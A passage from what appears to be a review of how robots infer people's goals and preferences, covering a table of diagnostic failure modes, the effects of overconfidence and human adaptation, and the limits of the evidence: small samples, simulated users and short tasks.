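| The robot predicts the person well, but they dislike it when it behaves the same way | A habit mistaken for a wish | Have people rate a copy of their own behaviour alongside alternatives, without labels | Learn the robot's cost function from reactions to the robot |
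| Corrections stop or predictions get worse after a period of good results | A person who has adapted | Withdraw the help for a few trials, compare the person's choices with their earlier ones, and ask about any change | Give recent behaviour more weight in forecasts, but don't treat silence as approval |
| The person misses in the same direction every time, or always takes the nearest option | A wrong model of how the person plans or understands the controls | Let them practise or take more time, and see if the pattern fades | Include the mistake in the model, or make the controls easier |

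Different causes can produce the same symptom. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) uses low confidence as a sign that the robot's features can't explain the person's behavior, but an unlisted goal or an unfamiliar joystick also lowers confidence. The tests in the table therefore change one thing at a time. If somebody pushes the arm away from the laptop on eight trips out of ten with an open cup and one out of ten with a closed cup, the lid is probably the missing feature. If they push it away on five trips out of ten with either cup, the lid is unlikely to be the explanation.

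Overconfidence is worth checking for early because it hides the other faults. A robot that is certain of the wrong goal won't ask a question or keep its distance. Lowering β only partly fixes the problem, since a robot that is unsure of everything is no help, and lowering β doesn't add a missing feature to the model.

Errors that arise as people adapt to a robot are the hardest to catch, because the robot may have passed every test when it was new. In *AToM* (2025), people became better at predicting a robot's path over repeated encounters, so their behaviour in the first few is a poor guide to how they behave later. Adaptation can also make people less careful. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) notes that people near a self-driving car may pay less attention because they expect the car to handle safety. A robot that learned from wary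 people would then wait for them to step aside when they don't intend to. Wrong predictions can cause collisions, as those of a rival prediction model did in 7 of 15 rounds in *AToM*'s simulated doorway. Builders should therefore repeat the tests after people have got used to the robot.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the studies with physical robots had between 10 and 40 participants, often students or people with technical backgrounds. That is enough to detect a large difference between two methods, such as whether people feel that a robot understood their pushes, but not to find problems that affect a minority. If one person in ten reacts badly to a robot, a study with 12 participants has a 28% chance of including nobody who does. Rare accidents are even harder to rule out, because a hundred trials without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

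Simulated partners allow thousands of trials, and much of the recent work on recipes, language and household help depends on them. But a simulated cook who never makes mistakes, or who chooses according to the noisy-rational model, matches the robot's assumptions. Such a test can show that the calculation works when those assumptions hold, but not how often they fail, which is what a builder most needs to know. Language models that play the user are less predictable, but they may not react as people do, and Patel and Chernova's two simulated users ranked the same pair of robots in opposite orders.

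The tasks are also short. Van der Spaa and colleagues' participants worked with each robot for less than five minutes, and Ghose and colleagues' physical trials covered a handful of recipes. In a review focused on work with physical robots, Hoffman and colleagues similarly found limited domains, unrealistic simplifications of what people intend, and mostly short-term predictions. They add that any inference quickly goes out of date because people adapt, but a session of a few minutes is too short to measure how quickly.

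Evidence from homes is the scarcest. Patel and Chernova used simulated households, and Hu and colleagues' participants tidied the researchers' objects. Ziebart and colleagues' set of taxi journeys is the largest record of everyday behavior. It is good evidence of which roads drivers take, but it doesn't show how those drivers would want a machine to drive them.
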